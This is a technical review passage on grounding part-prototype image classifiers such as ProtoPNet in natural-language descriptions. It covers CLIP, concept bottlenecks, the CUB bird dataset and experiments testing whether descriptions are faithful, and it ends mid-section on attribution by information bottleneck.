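# Grounding visual prototypes in natural-language descriptions for interpretable image recognition

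## Part prototypes, image descriptions, and what makes an explanation faithful

Interpretable image recognition is the study of image classifiers whose decisions a person can follow. One family of these classifiers uses part prototypes. Each prototype is a learned vector, or list of numbers, that represents a recurring image part, such as the head of one species of woodpecker. The classifier compares each prototype with every patch of a new image, and its explanation has the form "this part of the picture looks like that part of a training picture". Training requires only a class label for each image, so nobody has to mark parts such as heads and wings by hand.

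A part-prototype explanation shows two image patches side by side and leaves the viewer to work out what they have in common. Recent systems therefore add descriptions, which can be any text about an image or a class, from a full caption to a phrase such as "red crown". Some use the text during training to steer prototypes toward parts that have names, while others attach words to prototypes after training. Both approaches give the user something readable, but they also introduce a new risk that a phrase fits the image well yet misrepresents what the model computed.

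### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

Much of this work starts from ProtoPNet (prototypical part network). *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the model and tested it on photographs of 200 bird species. A convolutional network, which is a stack of learned filters, is pretrained on the large photo collection ImageNet. It turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid of feature vectors, with 128, 256 or 512 numbers in each. Each vector represents one patch of the image. The prototypes are vectors of the same length, and each species has ten, for a total of 2,000.

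The network then computes the squared distance d² between each prototype and each patch vector, that is, the sum of the squared differences between their entries. It converts this distance into a similarity score:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. Closer patches get higher scores. The 49 scores for one prototype form its activation map, which software can enlarge to the size of the photograph and lay over it as a heat map. Only the largest score goes on to the next step. It measures how strongly the prototype is present in the image, regardless of location.

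For each class, the linear last layer multiplies every prototype's similarity score by a weight and adds the results. For example, if a class has two prototypes whose best-matching patches lie at squared distances of 0.1 and 1, and ε is negligible, the similarities are log(1.1/0.1) ≈ 2.40 and log(2/1) ≈ 0.69. With class weights of 1.2 and 0.8, the class score is 1.2 × 2.40 + 0.8 × 0.69 ≈ 3.43. Softmax then turns the scores of all classes into probabilities.

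In an example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.499 on a head prototype of the correct species and 4.392 on a wing prototype. The logarithm in the score compresses a large difference in distance. If ε is 0.0001, the squared distances are about 0.0014 and 0.012, so the wing's is almost nine times the head's.

Training has three stages. In the first, the algorithm adjusts the filters and the prototypes together to minimise the sum of three terms. The first term is the usual penalty for wrong classifications. The second, the cluster loss, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of the image's class, averaged over all training images. The third, the separation loss, is the negative of the same average computed with the prototypes of all other classes, so minimising it increases that distance. During this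 stage, the class weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other class.

Neither loss includes a term for parts, colours or shapes. The cluster loss is low as long as any one patch of each image lies near a prototype of the right class. Chen and colleagues report that some prototypes ended up on the background, and they describe a way to prune these automatically. They also report that, in the trained model, the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the yellow wing stripes of one warbler species, although the training objective does not guarantee this.

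In the second stage, the algorithm replaces each prototype with the nearest patch vector from a training image of the same class, so that every prototype corresponds to part of a real photograph. To display a prototype, the software enlarges its activation map to the size of that photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5 per cent of pixels by activation. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, this replacement leaves a confident correct prediction unchanged as long as no prototype moves far. The third stage trains only the class weights, with a penalty that drives the weights between each prototype and the other classes towards zero, so that the network relies less on negative reasoning such as "this is species A because it is not species B".

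On cropped bird photographs, ProtoPNet was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the same backbone without prototypes, and with two backbones it was more accurate (76.1 per cent against 74.6 with VGG-16, and 78.0 against 75.1 with VGG-19). Moffett, Willard and colleagues later found, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, that comparing vectors by their angle instead of their distance makes the original ProtoPNet much more robust to the choice of training settings. The explanation works the same way with either measure.

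### The property that the picture does not name

When the heat map highlights a bird's crown and the matching prototype shows another crown, the network may have matched the red colour, the pointed outline, the feather texture, the blurred leaves behind the bird, or some mixture that has no name. The similarity score is a single number computed over at least 128 dimensions, and the side-by-side picture does not show what contributed to it. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) was an early attempt to explain such matches for prototypes that ProtoPNet had already learned. In *This Looks Like Those*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2023) instead showed several training patches per prototype. If all the patches are the same shade of blue, the viewer can reasonably guess that blue is what counts, but the patches do not confirm it.

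A more basic doubt is whether closeness in feature space has much to do with what people see. ProtoPNet's explanations depend on the assumption that two patches are close in feature space if and only if they look similar to a human. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) stated this assumption explicitly and found that it can fail in both directions.

Hoffmann and colleagues first took a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype scored highest on the bird's head. They used an optimisation procedure to find pixel changes that would lower the score there and raise it somewhere clearly wrong, such as the stomach. No pixel value could change by more than 8 on a scale of 255, too little for a person to notice. The network still gave the right species, but the heat map now sat on the stomach. To measure how often this works, they attacked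 the five highest-scoring prototypes on each of 200 correctly classified images, counting a success if any one of the five moved. They succeeded on 99.5 per cent of the images with a ResNet-18 backbone and on 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from images perturbed in this way, cut the rates to 34.0 and 27.0 per cent, but it also cut accuracy on clean images by about 20 points.

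One success in five attempts is a generous criterion, and ordinary photographs do not contain noise optimised against the model, so the result is weak evidence of how often heat maps are wrong in normal use. It does show that a high similarity score does not prove that the patch contains the part.

The second experiment needs no attacker, and it matters more for anyone who wants to describe prototypes in words. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and saved their training images as heavily compressed JPEG files, which leaves faint artefacts. Compression therefore indicated which half of the species a bird belonged to. When they replaced a compressed test image with its clean original, which looks nearly the same, the similarity scores dropped sharply and different prototypes scored highest. With ResNet-18, accuracy fell from 80.19 per cent on test images compressed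 in the same way as the training set to 44.75 per cent on the clean ones. The network depended on the artefacts, yet its explanations still showed pieces of bird. A caption such as "red crown" under one of those pieces would have been wrong about the model, and a reader could not have detected the error from the picture.

Compressing training images at random, regardless of species, removed most of the effect (74.70 per cent on compressed images, 76.32 on clean ones). But researchers can only randomise an artefact they know about. Hoffmann and colleagues meant their paper as a call for caution and did not dispute that prototypes are useful.

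Part of the gap comes from training on class labels alone. *PIP-Net* (Nauta, 2023) gives the example of clip-art scenes where two children are happy whenever the picture contains a sun or a dog. Predicting "happy" doesn't require telling suns from dogs, so a network could learn a single prototype for both, which no short phrase would describe correctly.

Later work has not closed the gap. *Birds look like cars* (2025) shows that someone with full access to a trained network can exploit the replacement step by choosing which images supply the nearest patches, filling the explanations with uninformative prototypes. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of open problems, reproduces a case in which a prototype classifier assigns similarities between 0.960 and 0.993 to bird parts that may look different to a person. It lists the mismatch between computed and human similarity as unresolved.

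### Sources of words: CLIP and concept bottlenecks

Grounding prototypes in language requires a way to compare images with text. Most systems use a vision-language model, which places both in one vector space. The standard example is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that turns a text into a vector with the same number of dimensions. The cosine similarity of the two vectors measures how well the image and text match. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, and it ranges from −1 to 1 and depends only on the angle between them.

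CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pairs, and the loss falls as each image becomes more similar to its own text and less similar to the other texts in the batch. To classify an image, a user writes a text for each class. The model computes the similarity between the image and each text, multiplies the similarities by a learned scale factor and applies softmax. The scale factor can go up to 100, so small differences in similarity can produce large differences in probability. If two texts have similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 to an image and the factor is 100, the first receives a probability of over 99 per cent.

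CLIP learned to match whole images with whole texts, which is an important limitation for part prototypes. A high similarity between a photograph and "a bird with a red crown" does not show where the crown is, or whether the word "red" or the word "bird" raised the score.

Concept bottleneck models are an older way of building words into a classifier. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write such a model as f(g(x)), where g scores named concepts in the image x, such as wing colour or beak shape, and f computes the class from those scores alone. A user can overwrite a wrong concept score and see how the prediction changes. The ordinary network misclassified 17.5 per cent of the bird images, compared with 19.9 per cent for a bottleneck model whose two parts were trained together and 24.0 per cent for one whose parts were trained separately.

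Training the concept and species predictors together improves accuracy because the species task can change the concept scores, but the scores may then no longer represent the concepts they are named after. Margeloiu (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, traced such models' concept scores back to the pixels and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. A unit labelled "wing colour" can predict wing colour accurately without using the wing's pixels, because the colour can be inferred from the species.

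Koh and colleagues needed concept annotations, human labels for whether each property is present. CLIP and its relatives have since removed that requirement, and *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes CLIP as the predominant backbone for concept bottlenecks today. Concept bottlenecks usually don't show where in the image a property appears. Wan, Wang and Chen, in *Interpretable Object Recognition by Semantic Prototype Analysis*, observe that a person explaining why an animal is a cat points at the ear and also says that it is pointed. Systems that ground prototypes in text aim to do both, using prototypes to locate the part and concepts to describe it. One of them, *PRISM*, uses descriptions to steer where prototypes activate and claims "faithful and semantically grounded visual explanations".

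### The birds behind most of the evidence

Most experiments in this field, including those of Chen, Hoffmann and Koh and their colleagues, use the photographs described in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset* by Wah, Branson and colleagues. The dataset (CUB-200-2011, or CUB) contains 11,788 images of 200 bird species. For each image, crowd workers clicked on 15 body parts or marked them as hidden, and the median of five workers' clicks became the part's recorded position, or keypoint. Workers also answered questions about 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups. Most of these concern the colour, pattern or shape of a particular part, and belly colour alone has 15 options.

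Researchers can use the keypoints to check a claim about location without asking people to judge a heat map. The attribute labels are less reliable. According to Koh and colleagues, each came from a single worker who was not a bird expert, and workers disagreed about details such as whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. They therefore took a majority vote within each species and kept the 112 attributes that were still present in at least ten species. As a result, every bird of a species has the same labels. If most males have a red crown, a brown-headed female may also be labelled red-crowned, and so may a bird whose crown isn't visible. A model can therefore score well on these labels by recognising the species and ignoring the crown.

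Caltech warns on the CUB web page that some of the dataset's images also appear in ImageNet, so pretraining on ImageNet may have exposed a backbone to part of the test set.

### Plausible and faithful

This section relies on a distinction from language research between plausible and faithful explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can be one without the other. They give the example of a separate text generator trained on human-written explanations, which is plausible but not faithful because it produces what people would say regardless of what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that convinces a judge but misstates the model's reasoning may be the worst outcome.

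ProtoPNet's designers argue that its explanations are faithful by construction, because the similarity scores it displays are used to compute the class score. The scores are indeed used this way, but Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a claim of inherent interpretability still needs checking. The JPEG experiment shows why: the displayed score was real, but it did not measure a likeness between two bird parts, as it seemed to. A caption adds another claim about what the score measures, one that is more specific and easier to believe.

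Jacovi and Goldberg also hold that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's computation, they would not need the explanation. A survey in which users prefer captioned prototypes therefore measures plausibility. They apply the same rule to correct answers supplied by people, since these describe what a model should do, and this makes CUB's annotations awkward to use. A keypoint can show where a bird's crown is, but not whether the model should have looked there, and a method is not more faithful because its heat maps agree with human annotations.

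In their view, faithfulness is a matter of degree, because any explanation short enough to read will leave something out and one can nearly always find a counterexample. Researchers have therefore turned towards measurement. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) implements 22 metrics, 13 of them new, to compare three prototype networks.

### Three questions about a prototype with words attached

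Suppose an explanation reads "red crown, +2.88" over a heat map, where 2.88 is the contribution of the first prototype in the worked example (1.2 × 2.40). The explanation is semantically faithful if the words name the property that activates the prototype, the heat map shows where it does so, and the property has the stated effect on the decision. Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold, so each needs its own test.

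**Does the prototype activate at the described place?** This is the easiest question to check on CUB, where keypoint-based scores compare the activation map with the position of the named part, such as the crown. A passing score shows only that the prototype activates there, which it would also do if the network were matching the outline of the head.

A faithful description names a property that the prototype responds to. Testing this requires changing that property and leaving the rest of the image alone, for instance by recolouring a bird's crown but keeping its shape. If the prototype's score hardly changes, "red" is the wrong word, even if the crown in the picture is red. The opposite failure is a prototype that responds to red but would respond just as strongly to a red berry next to the bird.

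**Does a prototype's activation move the class score as shown?** In ProtoPNet, each prototype's contribution to the class score is its weight times its similarity. But explanations normally show only the few most active prototypes, and *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) argues that such a selection can be misleading because it may not be enough to guarantee the prediction. In the worked example, the first prototype supplies 2.88 of the 3.43 points. If a rival species scores 3.2, the predicted class wins only with the second prototype's 0.55, which a display of the top prototype alone would omit.

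The maximum over positions also makes "+2.88" easy to misread. If the red crown were not there, the next-best patch would take its place, so the class score would not drop by the full 2.88. If that patch were at a squared distance of 0.3, its similarity would be log(1.3/0.3) ≈ 1.47, and the class score would fall by only about 1.12, even if every other prototype's score stayed the same.

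## Choosing descriptions and checking that their content matters

Any system that ties prototypes to words inherits the mistakes in those words. "Red crown" may be wrong for a species, or right for the species but wrong for the bird in one photograph. Even when it is right for both, it may make no difference because the vision-language model that compares text with image responds mainly to something else in the sentence, such as the species name. Careful reading catches factual errors, but only an experiment can show whether a description's content matters, and experiments on CLIP have mostly found that it matters little.

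### Where the text comes from

Captions that people write for individual images are the most expensive descriptions and the most specific. In 2016, Reed and colleagues collected ten human-written sentences for every CUB image, about 118,000 in all, and a team moving to another dataset would have to pay for the work again. Someone who looks at the photograph will normally call a brown bird brown and leave out a crown that is out of view. But human captions often fail to distinguish one bird from another. In *Grounding Visual Explanations*, Hendricks, Hu and colleagues (2018) needed false captions to train a checking model and considered pairing images with the captions of other images. These captions were frequently either very different from the true one or so similar that they fitted both birds.

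An attribute list for each class takes less work to produce, because the work grows with the number of species instead of the number of photographs. Its vocabulary is fixed in advance, so CUB's 312 attributes cannot describe a patch that fades at the edges. Its errors typically come from non-expert annotators and species-wide majority votes, as already described for CUB.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition*, report that a linear classifier's accuracy on CUB rose from 47.38 to 52.60 per cent when CLIP's similarity scores replaced the original human image-by-image labels for the same attributes. They conclude that the human labels are noisier. The comparison does not establish this, because 312 CLIP scores carry a lot of information about an image even when the words are meaningless, as their experiments with random words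 suggest.

Language models made class-level descriptions easy to produce. In *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, Menon and Vondrick (2022) asked OpenAI's GPT-3 for useful features that distinguish a given class in a photo. One query per class returns a short list of colours, shapes and parts, so CUB's 200 classes need 200 queries. GPT-3 wrote from the class name alone, which explains its typical errors. It described the taste and smell of a jackfruit. For "Vespa", which is a scooter in ImageNet, it described a wasp, because the word means "wasp" in Italian. It also occasionally repeated the same phrase word for word.

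Later systems used more text. LaBo (Yang and colleagues, 2023), a concept bottleneck model, uses 50 phrases per class by default, or 10,000 for CUB. For *PEEB*, Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for one short phrase about each of twelve body parts. That format suits part prototypes because each phrase comes with a location. They also checked the phrases for 20 CUB species by hand, which few teams do, and found at least one factual error in 45 per cent of them. Phrases about the back and the wings were wrong 60 per cent of the time, and phrases about the legs 20 per cent. Newer language models may well do better, but anyone who uses one should measure its error rate.

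A model that writes text from an image can caption each photograph, which takes 11,788 queries for CUB. This could give the detail of human captions without human writers. The characteristic error is to describe features that birds of the species usually have, whether or not the photograph shows them. Hendricks and colleagues worked with an early generator of this kind, a recurrent network that received both the image and the predicted species and was rewarded in training for mentioning features specific to the species. Human judges found every phrase correct in only 52.10 per cent of its sentences. Captioning models have improved a great deal since 2018, so this figure does not describe current ones. The error is still a risk wherever the prompt contains the species name, because a model can then write a fluent and typical caption without using the picture.

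### One description for many birds

Even a perfectly accurate field guide has the same weakness as CUB's majority-vote labels, because one text has to describe every photograph of the species. GPT-4's answer for the cardinal, which Pham and colleagues print in full, lists "vibrant red feathers" on the back, a "distinctive red crest" and "bright red plumage" on the breast. This describes the male, but the female is mostly buff-brown with touches of red. A training loss that matches her photograph to "bright red plumage" will reward whichever patch comes closest, perhaps her orange-red bill.

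Hidden parts cause a similar problem. PEEB, the classifier that Pham and colleagues built on these phrases, selects the best-matching image region for each of its twelve part names, even if that part is out of view. They acknowledge that a missing part can still receive a score above zero. If a male cardinal's head is behind a branch, the phrase "distinctive red crest" could therefore appear in an explanation next to a piece of branch.

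Better sources do not help a model recognize both sexes if they describe only one. In one demonstration, PEEB had no class for the eastern bluebird and classified a photograph of one as an indigo bunting. Pham and colleagues copied the bunting's twelve phrases and rewrote those for the throat and wings using a sentence from a birdwatching site that begins "Male Eastern Bluebirds". PEEB then classified the photograph correctly without further training. But the new class described a male, so the much greyer female would have to match the same words. Some generated phrases do mention sex, such as "bright red or vermilion plumage, especially in males", but CLIP turns the whole phrase into one vector and has no step that first checks the bird's sex.

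Menon and Vondrick average the scores of all of a class's descriptions so that a few missing features do not rule out the class. This is reasonable for choosing a species, but an explanation that prints the individual phrases can still include features that are missing from the image.

### Filters

Designers can remove some bad text automatically. The simplest filter deletes the class name from each description, because a text that still contains "cardinal" can match the picture through that word alone. A string search finds most of these names, and a threshold on the similarity between text vectors catches paraphrases. Bird names make the threshold hard to set, because a strict filter for "red-winged blackbird" will also delete "red patch on the wing", the most useful description of that bird.

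Non-visual phrases are harder to catch with a word list. In *VLG-CBM*, Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024) found "loud music" and "location" among the concepts of an earlier model. Prompting for the appearance of named parts prevents most of these phrases, though GPT-4 still described the cardinal's eyes as "small, black, and alert".

Repeated descriptions within one class add nothing, but a phrase that appears under several species may be either a shared feature or filler. Merging the copies does not correct a wrong description. For example, GPT-4 described the bellies of the blue bunting, the blue-breasted quail and a blue-fronted flycatcher as "soft, creamy white", but according to Pham and colleagues they are blue, cinnamon and yellow, respectively.

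None of these filters uses an image. Hendricks and colleagues built an early filter that does. Their system generates 100 candidate sentences for a photograph and splits each into phrases such as "red beak". A separate model, trained on a general collection of labelled photographs, finds the image region that best fits each phrase and returns a confidence score. Another network, the phrase-critic, takes the phrases, regions and confidence scores and scores how well the whole sentence fits the image. The system discards sentences that are not fluent and keeps the highest-scoring one that remains.

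To train the phrase-critic, they took true captions and changed a colour, a size or a part, so that "yellow belly" might become "yellow beak". The loss for each pair is

max(0, S_false − S_true + 1)

where S_false and S_true are the scores of the altered and the true caption. It reaches zero only when the true caption leads by at least one point. The altered captions stay close to the truth, which forces the network to attend to single words.

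Human judges looked at 2,000 test images and found every phrase correct in 61.97 per cent of the sentences that the phrase-critic chose, against 52.10 per cent without it (the text of the paper gives slightly lower figures, 59.67 and 51.49). Ranking sentences by the region finder's raw confidence gave 49.85 per cent, which is worse than no image check. Hendricks and colleagues had expected raw confidence to work poorly, because a belly has vaguer edges than an eye, so a correct "yellow belly" can receive much lower confidence than a correct "yellow eye".

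The phrase-critic also made mistakes, such as accepting "red beak" for a black-beaked bird that was holding a red fruit. It checks text against the picture, not against the classifier. Hendricks and colleagues call their sentences rationalisations, meaning that they give evidence for the decision but do not describe the network's internal activity.

Srivastava and colleagues apply the same idea to a whole concept list. An object detector that accepts free text as input searches each training image for the phrases written for that image's class. The system keeps detections above a confidence threshold and drops any phrase that the detector doesn't find in any image. It also uses the remaining detections to label the concepts in each image, so if the detector works, a brown female cardinal should be labeled as not having red plumage.

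This solves much of the trouble that class-level text causes, but two weaknesses remain. A single confidence threshold tends to delete accurate phrases about parts with vague edges, for the reason Hendricks and colleagues gave. The detector also searches each image only for phrases from its own class's list. A phrase that appears only in the cardinal's list is therefore marked absent from every photograph of another species, even if the photograph shows that feature, and a network trained on these labels can do well by recognising cardinals instead of the feature.

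### Random words in place of descriptions

Menon and Vondrick turn each description into a text such as "cardinal, which has a red crest", compute its CLIP score for the image, and average the scores over all the descriptions of a class. They keep the class name in the text because descriptions are relative (a "long tail" on a mouse is shorter than a "short tail" on an elephant). With the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, adding descriptions to the class names raised accuracy from 58.46 to 62.97 per cent on ImageNet and from 51.95 to 52.57 per cent on CUB. The method also appeared to explain its predictions without extra work, since the user can read which descriptions scored high.

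However, every text in the average contains the class name, so the accuracy gain does not show that the rest of the sentence helped. This field needs text controls, which repeat an experiment with the description removed, shuffled or replaced by random words. *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) kept the class name but replaced GPT-3's descriptions with random words such as "foot loud" and strings such as "jmhj, !J#m", using about 30 per class. Averaged over eight datasets, accuracy was 57.34 per cent with names alone, 58.56 with GPT-3's descriptions and 58.57 with the random text. On CUB, the figures were 51.28, 52.47 and 52.38. With two other versions of CLIP, GPT-3's descriptions beat the random text by 0.19 and 0.57 points.

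Roth and colleagues also found that much of the original ImageNet gain came from the wording of the baseline. When both conditions began with "A photo of a", the improvement from descriptions shrank from 4.51 points to 1.11. They attribute the remaining improvement mainly to averaging, since several texts built around the same class name give a steadier estimate of the class than a single text does, even if the added words mean almost nothing.

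The content of the descriptions affects CLIP's accuracy on some datasets but not others. When Roth and colleagues swapped whole description lists between classes, the eight-dataset average fell to 55.03 per cent, below the result with names alone. On satellite photographs, accuracy fell from 43.29 to 33.63 per cent. On CUB, accuracy was about the same with another species' list (52.52 per cent) as with the right one (52.47). The fact that the swapped lists still described birds does not seem to explain the CUB result, because when Roth and colleagues instead put a general category in front of each species name, "land use" gave 52.62 per cent and "bird" gave 52.23.

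CLIP's scores change with the descriptions when the classes differ as much as a forest and a motorway, but hardly at all when they differ in the colour of a bird's crown. This is awkward for part prototypes, which are supposed to explain that kind of small difference.

### Large lists and what they hide

Learned weights on concept scores are another reason a classifier can succeed with meaningless text. Yan and colleagues compared GPT-3's attributes with random combinations of one to five English words, training a linear layer on the CLIP scores in both cases. With 512 attributes on CUB, the random combinations did as well as GPT-3's attributes. They were still competitive with 256, but their accuracy dropped sharply with 64.

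This is because a linear layer can recover an image vector from its scores against enough different phrases, even if the phrases describe nothing in the image. Suppose the vector has two entries, 3 and 4, and two nonsense phrases produce the scores 3 + 4 = 7 and 3 − 4 = −1. Half the sum of the scores is 3 and half their difference is 4, so the layer can recover both entries and classify from them. CLIP's image vectors have 512 entries in this experiment, so 512 sufficiently different phrases can preserve everything in them.

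Srivastava and colleagues proved a general version, using random numbers in place of random words. Let the image vector have d entries and let the model compute k random concept scores from it. For any linear classifier with weights w on the original vector, the best linear classifier on the k scores has an expected squared error E(k) that satisfies

E(k) ≤ λ_max (1 − k/d) ‖w‖² for k < d, and E(k) = 0 for k ≥ d

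where λ_max is the largest variance of the image vectors in any direction. The bound falls in a straight line as the list grows and reaches zero once there are as many concepts as entries. LaBo's 10,000 phrases for CUB are far past that point, so its accuracy cannot show that the phrases are right.

To fix this, they limit each class to an average of five concepts and report a random baseline at the same limit. With a CLIP backbone on CUB, random concepts then reach 25.37 per cent accuracy, LaBo reaches 41.97, and VLG-CBM, whose concepts passed the detector filter, reaches 60.38. The method of Yan and colleagues falls to 3.63 per cent, but the comparison is harsh because their classifier connects every class to every concept, so the limit leaves it five phrases for all 200 species. Yan and colleagues report 60.27 per cent on CUB with 32 phrases in total and a different CLIP backbone.

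The limit only partly solves the problem. With a ResNet-18 backbone on CUB, random concepts score 68.91 per cent at five per class, ahead of an earlier concept bottleneck (53.51) and not far behind VLG-CBM (75.79). The model can select a different five of the 512 random scores for each species, which gives it many chances to find useful ones.

Pooled lists also make explanations harder to interpret, because the score of one species can depend on phrases that GPT-3 wrote for others. For example, a gull's phrase "webbed feet" might get a weight in the cardinal's score because it happens to track water in the background. Users would rarely notice, since the display shows only the top few phrases. When Srivastava and colleagues removed all but the five largest weights for each class, 81.40 per cent of LaBo's CUB predictions changed, compared with 0.12 per cent for their own model.

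ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes also outnumber the entries in each of its patch vectors, which have at most 512. The theorem does not cover the prototypes directly, because each one uses only its best-matching patch. Still, high accuracy in a captioned prototype network shows that the prototypes carry information about the species, but it does not show whether the captions fit.

### Taking the class name away

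Pham and colleagues ran the most informative test on birds by varying the name and the descriptions separately. They compared Menon and Vondrick's method with PEEB, which never receives a species name. PEEB matches twelve image regions with twelve phrases and adds up the scores. In the swapped condition, they took each phrase from an arbitrary different species.

| Text given to the classifier | Menon and Vondrick's method, CUB accuracy (%) | PEEB, CUB accuracy (%) |
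|---|---|---|
| Species name and its own descriptions | 53.78 | – |
| Species name and swapped descriptions | 52.88 | – |
| Own descriptions without the name | 5.89 | 64.33 |
| Swapped descriptions without the name | 0.59 | 0.88 |

Menon and Vondrick's method gets nearly all its accuracy from the species names. Its 5.89 per cent accuracy without names is still more than ten times the 0.5 per cent expected from guessing among 200 species, so the descriptions carry some information that CLIP can use. Common names matter in particular. When Pham and colleagues replaced every common name with the scientific one, such as "Painted Bunting" with *Passerina ciris*, accuracy fell to 7.66 per cent.

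PEEB's accuracy collapses when the text is wrong, which suggests that it uses the content of the descriptions, but its training explains part of the collapse. Pham and colleagues trained it on about 290,000 bird photographs paired with phrases from GPT-4. The photographs included the CUB species, though not the CUB test images. When the researchers left out all 200 CUB species, accuracy fell from 64.33 to 17.9 per cent, partly because there were fewer training photographs. Still, 17.9 per cent on species absent from this training is the best evidence in these experiments that a classifier can use the information in a description of a bird.

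The remaining gap suggests that PEEB partly learned which phrases go with which species, whatever the phrases mean in English. Its training text was wrong nearly half the time, if the sample of 20 species is representative. Pham and colleagues found that correcting the phrases after training did not by itself improve accuracy. PEEB had learned "creamy white" from birds with blue, cinnamon and yellow bellies, so it did not link the phrase to the color a reader would expect. They then picked 17 species for which PEEB seemed to respond correctly to the new wording and revised only those descriptions. Accuracy on these species rose by 10.8 points on average, and overall accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

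This matters for any system that trains on generated text. A model can depend heavily on its descriptions, and so pass the swapping test, even if those descriptions mislead readers. The test shows whether the text affects the model, but not whether the model links a phrase like "creamy white" to that color.

### Replies and later results

Menon and Vondrick had already offered evidence that a description's content matters when the class name does not help. They added a few photographs of two things that became famous after CLIP's training, the online game Wordle and the container ship *Ever Given*, to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. A search with GPT-3's descriptions found all the new photographs within the top ten results, whereas a search by name found none of the Wordle photographs and 10 per cent of those of the ship. The sample is tiny, and both things look unlike anything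 else in ImageNet. The result fits the pattern Roth and colleagues found, in which descriptions help with coarse differences.

In favour of generated text, their study also found that GPT-3's descriptions changed more of the predictions made from names alone than random words did, even on datasets where the random words were more accurate. Some of these changes corrected errors and others introduced them. The descriptions therefore affect CLIP's output in a way that random words do not, but apart from the benefit of averaging, the effect is harmful about as often as it is helpful.

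Work from 2025 and 2026 has reproduced the main finding. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) reports that CLIP's ResNet-50 version scores 55.3 per cent on ImageNet with class names alone, 59.5 per cent with descriptions added and 15.5 per cent when the names are then removed. Chance is 0.1 per cent, so the descriptions again provide some information, but far less than the 59.5 per cent accuracy suggests. The paper attributes this to writing descriptions from the class name, which can at best capture how a thing typically looks. In a dataset of sketches, for example, including "red" and "ripe" in the description of a strawberry makes every strawberry a worse match for its class.

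Another explanation is that CLIP compares the text with the whole image and loses small details. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) concludes that CLIP depends mostly on the label and has limited ability to recognise local features, and it proposes comparing descriptions with random crops of the image. *From Local Details to Global Context* (2025) reports that a cropping method reaches 56.91 per cent accuracy on CUB with ViT-B/32, against 52.69 for GPT-style descriptions on whole images and 52.04 for random words. With the larger ViT-L/14, the figures are 65.24, 63.26 and 62.27. The gap of about one point between descriptions and random words with ViT-L/14 is the largest on CUB in these comparisons. The paper's comparison does not include random words on the same crops, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the text and how much from the cropping.

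### Checks before training

Someone planning to ground prototypes in text can run most of the useful checks in an afternoon, before any prototype exists. The first check is to read the descriptions. Pham and colleagues found an error rate of 45 per cent by checking only 240 phrases, twelve for each of 20 species. If the error rate is similar, the descriptions should be corrected before training, because Pham and colleagues' experience with "creamy white" shows that later corrections may not take effect.

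The same sample can show how often a phrase that is true of a species does not fit an individual photograph. CUB labels hidden parts, so one can count the photographs in which the part named by each phrase is out of view. Looking at 20 or 30 photographs per species will also reveal differences between males and females. If a phrase fits only some of the photographs, the training loss should apply it only to those. This requires image-level captions or a detector with a separate threshold for each part.

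After that, the builder should run the four conditions in the table above on the vision-language model that will supervise the prototypes, using the species in the actual dataset. Swaps should stay between similar species, since a swap between a bird and a satellite image proves little. The random text should match the real descriptions in number of phrases, averaging and sentence template, and the test should be repeated over several random draws (Roth and colleagues used seven). If the real descriptions do better only when the species name is present, their advantage depends on the name, and a prototype trained on that signal will probably learn to recognise the species from whichever part of the image shows it most clearly.

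Systems that learn weights over many concepts need a random baseline with the same number of concepts per class. They also need a count of the predictions that change when every concept except the displayed phrases is removed. Good results on these checks show that the text is mostly true and that the supervising model can use it. The trained prototypes need separate text controls, because a classification loss can still pull them towards features that no description mentions.

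## Turning a description into a map of image regions

CLIP gives only one similarity score for the whole photograph, so even a good phrase comes without a location. To pull a prototype towards the crown, a system first has to work out which patches that score depends on. The result is a text-conditioned map, a grid of values that are high where the image supports the match with the text.

One way to find those patches is to remove most of the image and measure how well the remainder still matches. Ramanishka, Das and colleagues (2016) did this with a captioning network in *Top-down Visual Saliency Guided by Captions*. They wanted to know whether a caption contained "woman" because the network had detected one or because captions often start that way. They gave the network the feature vector of one region at a time and recorded the probability q that it assigned to a given word. The region's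 loss is log(1/q), and the map highlights the regions with the lowest loss. For example, if the network assigns "red" a probability of 0.5 from one region and 0.05 from another, their losses are 0.69 and 3.0. Later methods add noise to all regions at once and learn how much noise each can tolerate.

### Hiding features behind noise

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced information bottleneck attribution (IBA) for ordinary image classifiers. IBA blends the output of one layer of a trained network with random noise, using a mask that sets the proportions for every number in that output. For each image, an optimiser adjusts the mask to let through as little information as possible while keeping the correct class probable. The map shows where information still gets through after this adjustment.

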